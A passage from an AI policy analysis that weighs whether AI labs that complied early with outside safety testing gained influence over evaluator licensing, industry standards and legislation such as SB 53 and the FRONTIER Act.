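There is also a respectable public argument for self-certification, that licensing would slow a field already short of evaluators. Larkfield's biosecurity firm could start work under Anthropic's draft as soon as it certified itself, while under the FRONTIER Act it would have to wait for the Commerce Department to write rules and approve its application.

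The argument against self-certification is that it would add to the pressure on evaluators to be lenient, because an evaluator with no license to lose would worry mainly about losing the client. The draft also fits badly with Dario Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, since bank supervisors get their authority from the state and don't certify themselves.

Critics also objected to a provision that would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The company has one of the longest records of outside testing, but critics made it back down within days of proposing the text. Its record did not persuade safety advocates to accept weaker rules for evaluators, and may have led them to expect more.

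The draft could still succeed, since Representative Trahan has released only a summary of the updated FRONTIER Act. If the full text replaces licensing with self-certification, the change will match Anthropic's request. If the sponsors also explained the change by citing what METR or SecureBio had managed to do at Anthropic without a license, that would be better evidence of influence through early compliance than anything in the five cases so far.

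### A standards body of the labs' own

The leading labs have also been discussing an industry body to set standards. Such a body could give them influence without any change to a bill. SB 53 refers to industry best practices, and Illinois auditors will have to decide what counts as substantial compliance with a vaguely worded framework. A published industry standard would be the obvious thing for them to consult.

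Early compliers would have an advantage in such a body, because they could bring contracts, access procedures and test plans they had already used. Suppose Larkfield proposes its own 15-day biological test as the standard and a rival has never run one. The rival can object that a 15-day test costs too much, but it can't easily offer a tested alternative. The other members might then adopt Larkfield's procedure to get the work finished.

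The labs argue that they should coordinate because a company acting alone may lose ground to less careful rivals. Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver to allow this. But coordinating would let companies write the rules by which outsiders judge them, and they could agree on tests they all expect to pass. Giving evaluators and governments votes in the body that sets the standards would reduce that danger. If only the labs can vote, a standard could spread through several states' laws without any legislature examining it.

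### Did late compliers have less say?

Companies that resisted did at least as well as early compliers in influencing whether external evaluation would be required. Developers' objections weakened the EU clause in its second draft, and opponents of SB 53 got its audit requirement removed. The companies that resisted lost in the final EU Code and in Illinois, but nothing suggests that this was because they lacked experience with outside testers.

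Supporters seem to have done better on the details. Anthropic got a provision on safety protocols in SB 1047 and a response to its concerns about auditors in Illinois. Meta was slower to disclose outside tests, and these texts show no comparable change in its favor to a clause on evaluators. But Meta mostly wanted fewer rules, and a company that wants no audit has little reason to push for better-qualified auditors.

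Microsoft does not fit neatly into either group. It committed early, joining the 2023 White House commitments and publishing a safety framework, but it still asked for outside assessment to be optional and did not get that weaker rule.

Cooperation may have brought companies earlier access to the White House's secret review framework. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the three companies reported to have reviewed a draft, all had testing agreements with CAISI. Meta, which had been slower to join the reviews, appears in the reports only at a later meeting. Size doesn't explain that difference, since Meta is far larger than Anthropic. But Microsoft and xAI also had testing agreements, and neither is reported to have reviewed the draft. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't check whether the three companies' comments changed anything.
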